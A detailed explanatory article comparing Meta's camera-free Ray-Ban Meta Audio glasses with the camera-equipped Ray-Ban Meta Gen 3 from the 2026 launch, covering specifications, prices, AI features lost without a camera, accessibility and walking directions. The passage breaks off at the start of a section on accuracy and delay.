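# Ray-Ban Meta Audio and the Aviator: Meta's 2026 glasses with and without a camera

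## What did Meta announce, and which of the new Ray-Bans have no camera?

Meta announced two lines of smart glasses on 23 September 2026 at Connect, its yearly conference in Menlo Park, California: Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3), which takes photos and videos, and Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which has no camera. Both come from Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban. They look much like ordinary Ray-Bans, but have microphones and small speakers and let the wearer talk to Meta's AI assistant. According to *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a running account of the event, Ray-Ban Meta Audio is Meta's first pair of glasses without a camera.

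The new Ray-Bans without a camera are the Clubmaster, a retro style, and the rectangular Burbank. The three Gen 3 frames (the Aviator, the Wayfarer and the cat-eye Zena) all have cameras. Even the cheapest glasses Meta announced that evening, the $249 Meta Adventurer, have a camera.

Ray-Ban Meta Audio has no photo or video camera, according to a joint press release in French from Meta and EssilorLuxottica, 24matins' *EssilorLuxottica et Meta continuent de développer la catégorie des lunettes IA* (2026). The glasses still have microphones, which Meta says pick up the wearer's voice on calls more clearly than earbuds do.

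### What AI glasses are, and who makes them

"AI glasses" is Meta's term for glasses that let the wearer talk to an AI assistant without taking out a phone. The wearer says "Hey Meta" or presses a button, asks for something, and hears the reply through open-ear speakers, which sit in the arms of the glasses and play sound without covering the ear. In June 2026, Meta moved the assistant, Meta AI, to a new model called Muse Spark on its glasses in the United States and Canada. On glasses with a camera, the assistant can also use a picture of what is in front of the wearer. Meta (2025) has promoted glasses as the only kind of device that lets an AI "see what you see, hear what you hear". Ray-Ban Meta Audio has no camera, so its assistant can't see what the wearer sees.

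The glasses depend on a phone. To set up a pair, the owner switches them on, puts them in their charging case, waits for a light to flash blue and then adds them as a device in the Meta AI app, which is available for many iPhones and Android phones. After that, the glasses normally connect to the phone over Bluetooth. The more expensive Ray-Ban Display, a $799 model with a small screen in the lens, also needs a connected phone, according to Thurrott's *Meta Announces New Ray-Ban Display AI Glasses With Neural Band*. A person wearing camera-free glasses is therefore normally carrying a phone as well.

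Meta supplies the assistant, the app and the software updates. It-daily's *Smart Glasses Without Ray-Ban Branding* describes EssilorLuxottica as the design and manufacturing partner. EssilorLuxottica also brings the Ray-Ban and Oakley names, prescription lenses, and shop chains such as LensCrafters and Sunglass Hut, all of which a technology company would struggle to build from nothing. The shops also matter for fit, because both new models have adjustable temple tips, the ends of the arms that rest behind the ears, which a professional has to bend into shape.

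### From Ray-Ban Stories to Meta Glasses

The partnership's first product, Ray-Ban Stories, launched in 2021, according to Hypebeast's *Meta and Ray-Ban Unveil Next-Generation Smart Glasses*. These sunglasses had a camera and speakers but no AI assistant like the current one. Their successor, Ray-Ban Meta, added the assistant and went on sale on 17 October 2023 at prices from $299 (Meta, 2023). In April 2024 Meta began to roll out a feature that let the assistant answer questions about what the camera sees, according to VR & AR Wiki's *Ray-Ban Meta*.

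In September 2025 Meta released Ray-Ban Display and Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2). The Gen 2 glasses started at $379, recorded sharper "3K" video and ran for up to eight hours on a charge, twice as long as the first generation. Meta's product categories by then included camera AI glasses and display AI glasses, according to Auganix's *Meta Ray-Ban Display Glasses Launch With Built-In Screen and EMG Wristband*. Ray-Ban Meta Audio fits neither category because it has no camera or display.

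Two more launches came before Connect 2026. In March 2026 the companies released the Optics Styles, which Meta designed around prescription lenses. By then Meta had sold millions of pairs across the whole range, and its sales were more than tripling year over year. Meta Glasses, also made by EssilorLuxottica, followed in June, starting at $299 and carrying Meta's own name instead of an eyewear brand's. Their electronics match those of the Optics Styles, as it-daily noted, but they run slightly longer on a charge. All models up to that point had cameras.

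### The two models side by side

Most of the figures below come from launch coverage in *Meta Debuts New Ray-Ban AI Glasses With Canadian Pricing* (Quintet, 2026) and *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (Gangwar, 2026). They are Meta's figures, not independent measurements.

| | Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Clubmaster, Burbank | Aviator, Zena, Wayfarer (standard and large) |
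| Colour and lens combinations | 23 | 27 |
| Starting price in the US | $349 | $449 |
| Release | Pre-orders from 23 September 2026, shipping from 13 October | On sale from 23 September 2026 |
| Weight | 43 g | 51.5 to 53.8 g (range for Meta's camera models) |
| Battery life on one charge | Up to 12 hours of listening or "hands-free use" | Up to 9 hours |
| Camera | None | 12 megapixels, 3K video |
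| Controls | Voice | Voice, and an action button the wearer can customise |
| Prescription lenses | Yes, a wide range | Yes |

The weight range in the table covers Meta's camera glasses as a group, not the Aviator specifically. Quintet lists the action button among the improvements for Gen 3. It lists none for Audio, but Audio may still have buttons of some kind. Launch reports confirm that both Audio frames support prescriptions, while the "yes" for Gen 3 is based on Meta's general statement that all Ray-Ban Meta glasses do.

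### What the battery figures measure

Twelve hours against nine looks like a simple comparison. It is not quite one, because the two numbers may describe different kinds of use.

Gangwar describes the 12 hours as listening time. Quintet, working from the same announcement, describes them as "hands-free use", which could include music, calls, questions to the assistant and silence. Both reporters give nine hours for Gen 3 without defining the figure, but Meta's ratings for older camera models suggest a definition. Gen 2 is rated for up to eight hours per charge, but only five hours of continuous audio or voice calls, according to Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2)*. Meta also rates the Oakley Meta HSTN at eight hours of typical use and five of continuous audio, and the Oakley Meta Vanguard at nine and six.

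Gen 3's battery is rated for nine hours, one more than Gen 2's eight, so the rating is almost certainly for typical use with pauses rather than continuous playback. If Gen 3 has the same ratio of continuous playback to typical use as the older models, it would play audio continuously for about five and a half to six hours, though this is an estimate and not a published specification. If Audio's 12 hours are for continuous listening, it lasts about twice as long as Gen 3 at the same task. If they are for mixed use, it lasts a third longer, but the comparison is inexact because typical use of Gen 3 presumably includes some photos and video.

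Audio comes out ahead either way. In *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review*, published the day the glasses shipped, Bell (2026) also credited them with "way better battery life".

Audio's charging case holds a further 48 hours of use, or four full charges at 12 hours each. Android Central gives the same 48 hours for the Gen 2 case, which is six charges at eight hours each. The News International's *Meta's new Ray-Ban glasses put privacy first by ditching cameras* (2026) describes Audio's battery figures as comparable to those of Meta's existing range. That is true of the case, but the Audio glasses last four hours longer per charge than the Gen 2.

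### What the missing camera frees up

Ray-Ban Meta Audio is between 8.5 and 10.8 grams lighter than Meta's camera glasses, a difference of roughly a sixth to a fifth. The News International attributes this to the absence of the camera "and its supporting hardware". That explanation is reasonable, but it probably overstates how much of the difference is due to the camera.

One reason for doubt is the weight of the 2023 model. The first Ray-Ban Meta had a camera and weighed between 48.6 and 50.8 grams, according to VR & AR Wiki, so the lightest version was only 5.6 grams heavier than Audio is now. Gen 2 weighed a few grams more, 52 on average, and had twice the battery life, so a bigger battery may well explain the increase. The frames also differ. A clean test would compare the same frame with and without a camera, but Meta doesn't offer any frame both ways. Clubmaster and Burbank come only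 in Audio, and none of the Gen 3 frames comes in Audio.

Leaving out the camera frees space in the frame. On Gen 2, the camera sits at one side of the lenses, and the capture light, a small LED that shows other people when the wearer is taking a photo or video, sits at the other. The remaining electronics are in the arms and the front of the frame. Glasses that take no pictures don't need the camera module, and they need much less storage than Gen 2's 32 gigabytes, which hold about 500 photos and 100 half-minute videos. Meta and EssilorLuxottica call Audio the slimmest glasses in their range. The space freed at the front must have helped, but it can't be the only reason, because Gen 3 is also slimmer than its predecessor and still has a camera.

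Power is the least obvious of the three. A wearer who films a lot, or often asks the assistant to look at something, drains the battery faster than one who can do neither. That would explain why Audio lasts longer in mixed use, but not why it lasts longer in continuous listening, since the camera on a Gen 3 pair is idle during a podcast. If Audio really does play for 12 hours and a camera model for about six, Meta has either fitted a larger battery or used electronics that draw less current. Dropping the camera could indirectly allow either, since a larger battery could fill the space and a chip that never handles video can be simpler. But a much larger battery would be odd in a lighter pair, so more efficient electronics seem the more likely cause. The capacities of the two batteries would show which explanation is right.

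Some differences between the models have nothing to do with the camera. The number of colour and lens combinations depends on how many frames and finishes the companies chose to make, and the action button is also a design choice. Both models have adjustable temple tips, and the companies plan to bring Muse, Meta's new AI agent for carrying out tasks, to all of their AI glasses in the United States.

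### The Aviator and the other changes in Gen 3

The Aviator is the teardrop-shaped sunglass frame that Ray-Ban made famous as eyewear for pilots. In the press release on 24matins, the companies write that its arrival in the Gen 3 collection celebrates 90 years of the brand. Quintet and Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet*, instead describe a 90th anniversary of the Aviator, and both connect it to a limited edition in a vintage colour that Meta sells alongside the regular Aviators. The discrepancy is small because the brand grew out of that design in the late 1930s. The choice has no technical reason in either account, and nothing about the Aviator makes it especially suitable for a camera or unsuitable for a camera-free version later.

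The Zena is the other newcomer to the line. The Wayfarer has been part of it since 2023.

Gen 3's camera is the same as before. Gangwar reports that it has 12 megapixels and records 3K video, and that the glasses have a slimmer body. The battery lasts an hour longer than Gen 2's, and there are six microphones instead of five. Meta says the new microphone arrangement cuts more than 90 percent of background noise, which should help with calls and spoken commands on a busy street. The temple tips are adjustable, and the action button can open Meta AI immediately or start another feature the wearer chooses.

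Some of these features were already in Meta's range before September. In June, Meta had put an action button on its own-brand glasses, which had a battery life of over eight hours. It also announced "dynamic photo" that month, which takes several frames in quick succession and recommends the best one, though Quintet lists it among Gen 3's new features. Gen 3 offers all of these in a Ray-Ban frame. Bell (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review*, found the glasses "only slightly better than other recent models".

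Later in 2026, Meta plans to let its glasses record and play video with Dolby Atmos sound, a format that places sounds all around the listener. Gangwar expects only the latest Ray-Bans to get it, but Meta did not say so at the launch.

### Prices and countries

Gen 3 has the same camera as Gen 2 but starts at $449, which is $70 (18 percent) more than the $379 Meta charged for Gen 2 a year earlier. Bell (2026) called this a "price hike" in *Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 hands-on* on the day of the announcement, and still thought the upgrades "cost too much" in the full review on 20 November.

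Ray-Ban Meta Audio starts $100 below Gen 3, but the lack of a camera doesn't by itself explain the difference. Audio is only $30 cheaper than Gen 2 was at launch, and it costs $100 more than the Meta Adventurer, which has a camera and went on sale on 23 October at $249. The brand and the age of the design seem to affect the price at least as much as the hardware does.

Canadian prices point the same way. Ray-Ban's Canadian website listed these at launch, as Quintet reported:

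| Frame | Model | Price in Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Clubmaster | Ray-Ban Meta Audio | 429 |
| Burbank | Ray-Ban Meta Audio | 519 |
| Wayfarer | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | 599 |
| Aviator | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | 649 |
| Zena | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | 649 |

The two camera-free frames differ in price by $90. A Wayfarer with a camera is only $80 more than the Burbank, the more expensive of the two. For a Canadian buyer, the choice of frame can therefore change the price more than the choice between a camera and none. Canadian delivery dates also differed from the American ones, with estimates of 5 October for Gen 3 and 22 October for the Clubmaster.

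Outside North America, it is less clear where each model will be sold, because the companies announced new markets for their glasses in general and not model by model. *Meta Connect 2026* lists Singapore, South Korea, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as immediate additions, with Brazil to follow, but applies the list to Meta Glasses, the own-brand line. EssilorLuxottica's release on 24matins says its AI glasses will go on sale over the following months in Poland, Portugal, Israel, South Africa, Indonesia, Thailand, Hong Kong, New Zealand, Malaysia and the Philippines. Neither list shows that the Clubmaster or the Aviator will be sold in those places. European buyers may also confuse two launches dated 13 October, when Audio began to ship and Ray-Ban Display, the model with a screen and a camera, was due in France, Italy and Germany at €899.

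## Which AI features work without a camera, and which are lost?

Unlike the Aviator, the Clubmaster has no camera, so it lacks the AI features that need a picture but keeps most of those that start with speech. The assistant is the same on both because it runs mostly on Meta's servers. The glasses collect sound and, on camera models, pictures.

### The path of a spoken request

Suppose the wearer asks, "Hey Meta, who won the hockey game last night?" A small program on the glasses checks the microphone audio for the words "Hey Meta", and the rest of the assistant stays idle until the program detects them. The microphones then pick up the question.

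The glasses send the question through the phone's internet connection to Meta's servers, where an AI model interprets it and composes an answer. The answer returns through the phone, and the open-ear speakers play it as speech. Since 2024, according to Meta, the wearer has had to say "Hey Meta" only before the first question of a conversation. Sunglass Hut notes that the wearer can also continue the conversation later in the app.

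Some commands, such as calling someone or turning the music down, mostly control the phone and its apps and don't need an AI model to compose anything. The assistant wouldn't respond to any command on either the Aviator or the Clubmaster if the phone's battery were flat. Both pairs of glasses also send the wearer's speech to Meta, so removing the camera doesn't determine what happens to voice recordings.

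Meta's switch to Muse Spark shows that the glasses themselves contribute little to the AI's answers. Meta began the rollout in May 2026 and included the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta, according to Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1* (2026). A pair bought in 2023 could therefore get a 2026 AI model without new hardware.

### Where a visual request needs a picture

Now the wearer stands in front of a statue and asks, "Hey Meta, who is this?" The request starts the same way, but the words don't identify the statue, so the camera takes a snapshot and the phone sends it to Meta's servers with the question. The model analyses the two together, and the answer comes back as speech. Storyfa's *Meta Ray-Bans, 6 Months Later*, an account of using the glasses in early 2024, describes the same sequence of snapshot, analysis and spoken reply.

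Ray-Ban Meta Audio has no camera, so it can't take the snapshot needed to answer a question about what the wearer sees. The question can still reach Meta's servers, but without a picture the model can't recognise a statue in front of the wearer.

As a rough test, a feature can work without a camera if a knowledgeable friend could do the same job over an ordinary phone call. The friend could give a museum's opening hours or explain a phrase the wearer has just heard, but could not read a menu on the table. The wearer can sometimes get around this by describing what they see. They can spell out a two-word French sign and ask what it means, though most visitors to Tokyo can't do that with a Japanese sign. A wearer who knows which square they are standing in can ask about the church there. Spelling out longer text takes more time, and these workarounds fail when the wearer doesn't know how to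 describe what they are looking at.

### The features in three groups

The table below sorts the main features by what they need. A "yes" for Ray-Ban Meta Audio means launch material or a reviewer confirms the feature. One review, Tom's Guide's *I tried Ray-Ban Meta's camera-free AI glasses*, covers a week of wearing the Audio model with Meta's assistant available throughout. "Should work" is an inference based on the glasses having the parts the feature needs and Meta already offering it on camera models. Meta's current list for the Audio model is worth checking before buying the glasses mainly for one of these "should work" features.

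| What the feature needs | Feature | Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sound | Questions to Meta AI | Yes | Tom's Guide |
| Only sound | Phone calls | Yes | Meta's launch claims about call quality |
| Only sound | Music and podcasts | Yes | Bell's review, which praises the "solid audio" |
| Only sound | Sending messages by voice | Should work | Microphones, speakers and phone |
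| Only sound | Live translation of speech | Should work | Microphones, speakers and phone |
| Only sound | Conversation Focus | Should work | Microphones and speakers |
| A camera | Photos and videos | No | No camera |
| A camera | Describing a scene or naming a landmark | No | No camera |
| A camera | Reading a sign, menu or label | No | No camera |
| A camera | Scanning a code | No | No camera |
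| A camera | Showing the wearer's view on a video call | No | No camera |
| Sound, and a camera for some uses | Video calls | Voice through the glasses, picture from the phone | Microphones, speakers and phone |
| Sound, and a camera for some uses | Reminders | Spoken notes only | Microphones and speakers |
| Sound, and a camera for some uses | Calendar entries | By dictation, not from a poster | Microphones and speakers |
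| Sound, and a camera for some uses | Muse, Meta's AI agent | Spoken tasks, once it arrives in the US | 24matins, by implication |

Live translation needs only sound. The microphones pick up the other person's speech, software translates it, and the wearer hears the result through the open-ear speakers, as Meta (2024) described when it announced the feature for Spanish, French and Italian. In June 2026 Meta added 14 languages, including Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi, for a total of 20 on its own-brand glasses. Translating printed text, such as a menu, requires a camera, so the Clubmaster can't do it.

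Reminders still work without a camera, but the wearer has to dictate them. Ray-Ban advertises that the assistant on a camera model can note information and recall it later. To remember a parking space, a Clubmaster wearer has to say "level three, bay 42" aloud, while an Aviator wearer could have the camera record the number. Dictating is slower, but the wearer chooses what the note says.

Voice control of music also works without a camera. Meta's *AI Glasses v21 Software Update* added French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish commands for playing and identifying songs on the Ray-Ban and Oakley models of the time. Hall (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta glasses get a genuinely useful upgrade*, pointed out that walking directions, which reached the glasses in October 2026, also need only sound.

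### Muse Spark and Muse

Meta promised three kinds of improvement from Muse Spark, the model that composes Meta AI's answers: smarter answers on subjects such as sports scores and restaurants, a better understanding of what the wearer is looking at, and more help with habits and calendars. Audio owners can benefit from the first and most of the third. The second requires a camera, and it is a large part of what Muse Spark added to the glasses. Wareable's *Meta uses its own $299 frames to debut the Muse Spark AI* highlights faster handling of visual requests, such as identifying landmarks and scanning schedules. Improvements to the assistant will therefore not always reach both versions of the glasses, even though they share it.

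Muse, the agent that carries out tasks, is more ambitious. At Connect, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as an upgrade from single answers to a continuing conversation, all of which the agent keeps in context. It would also work on tasks in the background, according to 赵's report *Meta Connect大会* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Zuckerberg expected most uses to stay free and Meta to earn a small commission on purchases the agent arranges.

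Ray-Ban Meta Audio should get Muse, since the agent is planned for the whole range in the United States. The joint release on 24matins includes Audio in that range but doesn't name it in the passage about Muse. The timing is less clear, as the release says "soon" while 赵 reports that Zuckerberg spoke of the following weeks.

The lack of a camera affects some Muse tasks more than others. The agent can book a table or follow up on a delivery for a Clubmaster wearer because neither task requires an image. Reordering the coffee on the kitchen counter is easier if the agent has a picture of the packet, although the wearer could also read the label aloud. Tasks that people already handle by phone or email should be affected least.

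These features also depend on location. Owners in Canada get Muse Spark, but the launch plans don't include Muse or the new hearing software there, whether or not the glasses have a camera.

### Conversation Focus

Conversation Focus helps the wearer hear the person they are talking to in a noisy place. It boosts that person's voice through the glasses' speakers and helps separate it from the background, according to GadgetGuy's *Longer-lasting Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 glasses boost voices in crowds*. Meta announced the feature in September 2025 alongside the Gen 2 glasses and delivered it later in a software update.

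Devices generally make a voice easier to hear by comparing the sound from several microphones. Sound reaches the microphones at slightly different times depending on its direction, so the timing for a voice straight ahead differs from that for a clatter at the side. Software can use those differences to strengthen sound from one direction and weaken the rest. The speakers then play the strengthened voice without blocking the ear, so the wearer hears it on top of the ordinary sound of the room.

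Because the glasses leave the ear open, the wearer also hears the real voice directly, and would notice an echo or a hollow sound if the boosted voice arrived even a few hundredths of a second later. A trip through the phone to a distant server and back would take much longer than that, which is a good reason to process the sound on the glasses. The sound therefore travels from the microphones to a chip in the frame and then to the speakers, a shorter path than a question to Meta AI takes.

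That short path is also why Meta's decision to charge for the feature annoyed some people. In July 2026, the hearing-aid website HearingTracker noted reports that Meta had begun limiting Conversation Focus to three hours a month for people without a paid plan. Meta One Premium, at $19.99 a month, raises the limit to 15 hours. Henderson (2026), in *Meta locks essential Ray-Bans feature behind a paywall*, apparently writing about the same change, objected that the feature runs on the glasses and not in the cloud. This weakens the argument companies often make that subscriptions cover the cost of running servers.

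The limits are tight for anyone who needs the feature every day. Three hours a month is about six minutes a day, and 15 hours is about half an hour. These limits might cover a few dinners in loud restaurants, but they would not cover a working week for someone who struggles to follow meetings.

Conversation Focus doesn't need a camera, and Ray-Ban Meta Audio has the microphones and speakers for it. It may perform differently than on the camera glasses, because separating voices depends on how many microphones a frame has and where they sit.

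### Hearing Enhancement

Hearing Enhancement is for adults who feel they have mild to moderate hearing loss. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared the software for that purpose. Meta and EssilorLuxottica plan to launch it in the United States later in 2026, for a single payment or by subscription, according to their press release on 24matins. 赵 gives the price as $150, says the feature may instead be included in Meta One, and compares it to the one on Apple's AirPods Pro.

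Apple's earbuds use the results of a hearing test to amplify the pitches that the user hears poorly, separately for each ear. If Meta's software works similarly, it will adjust the sound around the wearer to match the wearer's hearing. Conversation Focus instead amplifies one voice, and it doesn't need information about the wearer's hearing. A person with hearing loss might want both, using the hearing adjustment all day and Conversation Focus in a crowded room.

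Glasses are at a disadvantage here because an open-ear speaker can only add to the sound already reaching the eardrum, while an earbud can seal the ear canal and control most of that sound. The speaker also sits close to the microphones, and if they pick up too much of its output, the device starts to whistle, which is called feedback.

EssilorLuxottica already sells hearing-aid glasses that face the same difficulties, called Nuance Audio, without a prescription. HearingTracker reports that in tests by HearAdvisor, an independent laboratory, they scored above average for speech in quiet and in noise but below average on feedback. They still earned an A grade and ranked in the top quarter of the over-the-counter hearing aids the laboratory had tested, so hearing aids in a glasses frame can work well. In its test of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, HearingTracker recommended Nuance Audio to people who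 want more hearing help and can do without wireless features. That test dealt mainly with Conversation Focus, so it doesn't show how the FDA-cleared software will perform.

The launch release describes Hearing Enhancement as software for AI glasses in general and doesn't list supported models, so it may not run on Ray-Ban Meta Audio. Hearing software usually has to match the particular microphones and speakers it runs on. The glasses would otherwise suit it well, because they are light, run for up to 12 hours and have no camera to explain at a doctor's office. The total would be $499, with $349 for the glasses and $150 for the software. Someone with hearing loss would do better to wait for a list of supported models before buying the Clubmaster.

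### One afternoon with each pair

These differences add up for, say, an English-speaking traveller spending an afternoon in Montreal, where many signs and menus are in French and Meta AI runs on Muse Spark. The traveller makes six requests wearing an Aviator, then repeats them on a second visit wearing a Clubmaster.

| Request | Aviator (Gen 3) | Clubmaster (Audio) | Can the phone's camera stand in? |
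|---|---|---|---|
| "Find me somewhere nearby for lunch" | Works | Works | Not needed |
| "What does this menu say?" | Works | Fails | Yes |
| Translate what the waiter says | Works | Should work | Not needed |
| "What is this building?" | Works | Fails | Yes |
| "Tell Anna I'll be at the hotel by six" | Works | Should work | Not needed |
| Show a parent the view from Mount Royal on a video call | Works | Fails | Yes |

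Three of the six requests fail on the Clubmaster, but the phone can handle all three. The Verge Today's *Meta* (2026) reports that the Meta AI app has a "live AI" feature, which lets the user point the phone's camera at something and ask about it. The traveller can use this for the menu and the building. For the video call, the traveller can hold up the phone to show the view and still talk and listen through the glasses. An Aviator owner may do much the same, since Ray-Ban describes switching between the phone's camera and the glasses' camera during a call.

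Without a camera in the glasses, the traveller mostly loses convenience, because using the phone instead means taking it out, opening an app and holding it in one hand. That hardly matters in a restaurant, but it does on a bicycle or with a suitcase in each hand. The phone may even work better for a menu, because its screen can show the whole translation, while the glasses have to read out every dish.

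The translated conversation with the waiter is awkward with either pair. The traveller hears the waiter's French in English, but the waiter has no glasses, so the traveller has to take out the phone and let it show or speak the reply in French.

"Works" in the table means that the hardware allows it. Tech Edition's *Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses review* found Meta AI inconsistent on a camera model. It struggled with context and got stuck in loops of permission requests, while the speakers and microphones were the most reliable part. An Aviator wearer might therefore get fewer than six good answers. The count of three failures also reflects the choice of a sightseeing trip. The Clubmaster might not fail at all during an afternoon of errands at home, with calls, a shopping list and a podcast.

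### Blind and low-vision users lose most

A visual request saves a sighted traveller from looking something up, but it can replace looking altogether for a blind person. Meta reported in 2025 that blind and low-vision people, including US veterans, use the assistant to find things in a room, identify what is in front of them and read food labels in shops. These uses all need a camera. Rehabilitation centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs issue Ray-Ban Meta glasses to veterans with sight loss, and the Blinded Veterans Association was preparing a guide to using them.

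Be My Eyes, which connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers over live video, also needs a camera. Meta announced a partnership with the service at Connect in 2024. Slator's *Meta Glasses Language AI Features* explains that the volunteer sees the view from the wearer's glasses and describes it aloud. A volunteer can help where an AI answer might be wrong or too general, for instance by guiding the wearer's hand to the right button on an unfamiliar machine. With Ray-Ban Meta Audio, the volunteer would hear the wearer but could not see what is in front of them.

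A blind user could use a phone here too, since Be My Eyes began as a phone app, and listen to the volunteer through the Clubmaster's speakers. But a phone is a much worse substitute for a blind user than for the traveller in Montreal. Someone who can't see the label has trouble aiming a camera at it, and one hand may already be holding a cane or a guide dog's harness. The main reason to put a camera in the glasses is that it points roughly where the wearer's face points and leaves both hands free.

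The Clubmaster can still help a blind person with calls, messages and spoken directions, and its open-ear speakers don't block the sound of traffic. But a pair with a camera is almost certainly the better choice for a blind buyer who can afford only one, and the Meta Adventurer, which has a camera, costs less than the Clubmaster.

People with hearing loss, by contrast, lose little without the camera, because the features Meta has built for them need microphones and speakers. The longer battery life also matters more to those who want help all day. The camera-free model's accessibility therefore depends on the user's disability. It lacks the most valuable feature for one group of disabled users but may suit people with hearing loss better than the Aviator does.

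### Does it offer more than earbuds and a phone?

Ray-Ban Meta Audio offers little AI beyond what a phone and an ordinary pair of earbuds provide. The model that answers the wearer runs on Meta's servers, and anyone with the Meta AI app can talk to it through earbuds connected to a phone. Earbuds also handle calls, music and voice messages, and the AirPods Pro had a hearing feature before Meta announced its own. Glasses with a camera have an advantage over most earbuds because the camera sits near the wearer's eyes, but Ray-Ban Meta Audio has no camera.

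The remaining benefits are mostly comfort and habit. Someone who already wears glasses can use the assistant all day without putting anything in their ears. They can hear a colleague or an approaching car while a podcast plays, and "Hey Meta" works without opening an app first. For people who need prescription lenses, part of the price also covers a frame they would have had to buy anyway.

Earbuds block noise on a train, fit in a pocket and keep the sound more private than open-ear speakers, which can leak a little to the next seat. A person who doesn't need glasses would have to wear the Clubmaster as sunglasses, or with plain lenses indoors, to use the assistant all day.

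Caswell, the Tom's Guide reviewer, was more favourable than this comparison suggests. Caswell first saw the Audio glasses as essentially sunglasses with speakers, but after a week judged that removing the camera had made Meta's glasses more useful. That is one person's experience, and it fits a product whose value comes from being on the wearer's face when a question or a call comes up. That can justify the purchase for someone who already wears glasses all day, but someone who mainly wants to talk to Meta AI can get nearly all of the Clubmaster's functions from the app and the earbuds they already own.

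## How do the walking directions reported in October 2026 work without a camera?

The directions need no camera because the phone supplies the wearer's location and the instructions are short enough to speak. The wearer names a destination, and the open-ear speakers play an instruction before each turn.

### Older than the October headlines

The walking directions came with v128, an update to the glasses' software. *Meta Just Made Navigation on Its Smart Glasses a Lot More Useful* (Pero, 2026) described the update on 31 August, about three weeks before Connect, so the directions did not begin as a feature of the camera-free model. They were more than five weeks old when Hall's article of 7 October 2026 presented them as a new upgrade.

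When Meta launched its own-brand glasses in June, it wrote that pedestrian navigation was "coming soon for displayless glasses", meaning glasses without a screen in the lens. The feature arrived about two months later.

The October coverage probably reflects Meta's practice of releasing software in stages. Keverenge (2026), in *Your Meta glasses just got better at telling you where to go*, reported on 6 October that v128 had become widely available and that the next update, v129, was starting to reach owners. A day earlier, Schoon (2026) had covered both updates together in *Meta rolling out audio upgrades, turn-by-turn navigation for Ray-Ban smart glasses*. The directions came with v128 and v129 brought two sound settings, but a reader could easily attribute the directions to v129.

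Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) label the June update v26, so v128 is probably v28 in the same series.

### From the request to the next turn

If a wearer in New York says, "Hey Meta, navigate to Times Square," the glasses pass the words to the phone, as with any other request to Meta AI. The phone adds its own location, which it gets mainly from satellites. Meta's *GPS navigation with AI glasses*, a guide mostly about the Ray-Ban Display, explains that plotting a route is too complex for the glasses alone. They rely on Meta AI, which they reach through the phone, to combine the location with map data.

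The directions are a sequence of turns. As the wearer walks, the phone keeps updating its position, and an instruction such as "In 100 meters, turn right" plays when a turn is close. If the wearer takes a detour, Meta AI works out a new route. The wearer can also ask for the next turn or for the last instruction to be repeated.

The wearer can also start a route without speaking. Keverenge describes finding a place in a map app on the phone and sharing it with the Meta AI app, after which the directions start on the glasses. The wearer has to take out the phone once, but this avoids likely problems with speech, such as a street name they can't pronounce or a café chain with several branches nearby.

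If a destination is too far to walk to, Meta AI sends driving directions to the phone. The reports don't give the cutoff distance. They also don't mention cycling or public transport directions, so a cyclist or bus passenger still needs a separate map app, whose spoken instructions can play through the glasses.

Before v128, according to Pero, wearers got spoken directions through the glasses by starting navigation in another company's app and listening over Bluetooth, or by asking Siri or Google Assistant on the phone. The update let them start directions by saying "Hey Meta", which is convenient when their hands are full but a smaller change than "turn-by-turn navigation" suggests.

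### Which glasses have the directions, and where

Gear Live's *Meta's Screenless Ray-Bans Now Do Turn-by-Turn Walking Directions* (2026) lists the ordinary Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses as having gained the feature. It is less certain whether Ray-Ban Meta Audio had it on 13 October, the day it began to ship. Keverenge's report, from a week earlier, doesn't mention the model. The directions should still work on a Clubmaster, because Audio has the microphones and speakers they need and v128 came out before the glasses did. Meta's phrase "displayless glasses" also literally includes Audio, although Meta used it three months before announcing the model. A buyer who wants the glasses mainly for the directions would be safer confirming this with Meta or a shop first.

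Meta says walking directions in v128 are available in the United States, Puerto Rico, Canada and "select cities". Gear Live complained on 1 September that Meta had not published a list of those cities. The closest available list is on a Meta help page about walking directions on the Ray-Ban Display, which names London, Manchester, Paris, Rome, Milan and Naples outside North America. Those cities would be an obvious choice for the other glasses too, but Meta wrote the list for a different model.

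Receiving the update doesn't guarantee the features either. Keverenge cites a British owner of first-generation Wayfarers who received v129 in early October but still had no Conversation Focus and found that the translation option had disappeared from the app. Owners in Peru and Texas also reported getting v129. These are single posts on Reddit, but they show why an owner abroad can't tell from the version number alone whether the directions will work.

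The reports don't list the supported languages. All their example commands are in English, so it is unclear whether someone in Montreal can ask for directions in French.

### Sound alone against a map in the lens

The Ray-Ban Display had walking directions first. It too gives spoken instructions, and it also shows a small map in the lens with upcoming turns and nearby landmarks. The wearer can browse cafés or parks on the map and choose whether it always faces north or rotates with them. They can also mute the voice and follow only the map.

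In the United States, at least, v128 brought the other glasses level with the coverage of the more expensive Display. Pero wrote that the Display's directions worked only in select cities, but that was out of date for the United States. Meta extended them to the whole country from the week of 14 May, according to its release notes, and has since advertised them for "every US city".

Gear Live argues that sound suits walking better than a screen does, because a map in the lens draws the eyes away from the crossing. It also describes the drawbacks of having no screen. A wearer who mishears a street name has nothing to look at. At a junction of five streets, "turn left" could mean either of two, and after stopping to look in a shop window, the wearer can't confirm that they are still on the route. This assessment is opinion rather than a test result, but the weaknesses follow from the design.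 Asking for a repeat helps with a misheard name but not with an ambiguous turn.

In practice the gap is narrower because everyone who wears the camera-free glasses also carries a phone with a map. They can listen to directions for most of the walk and check the phone at a confusing corner. Display owners pay more than twice as much, partly to avoid taking out the phone.

A map in the lens is of little use to a blind wearer, who has to rely on the spoken instructions.

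### Accuracy and delay

None of the launch reports include measurements of how accurate the directions are or how late they arrive, so the best available way to judge both is by how the parts work.

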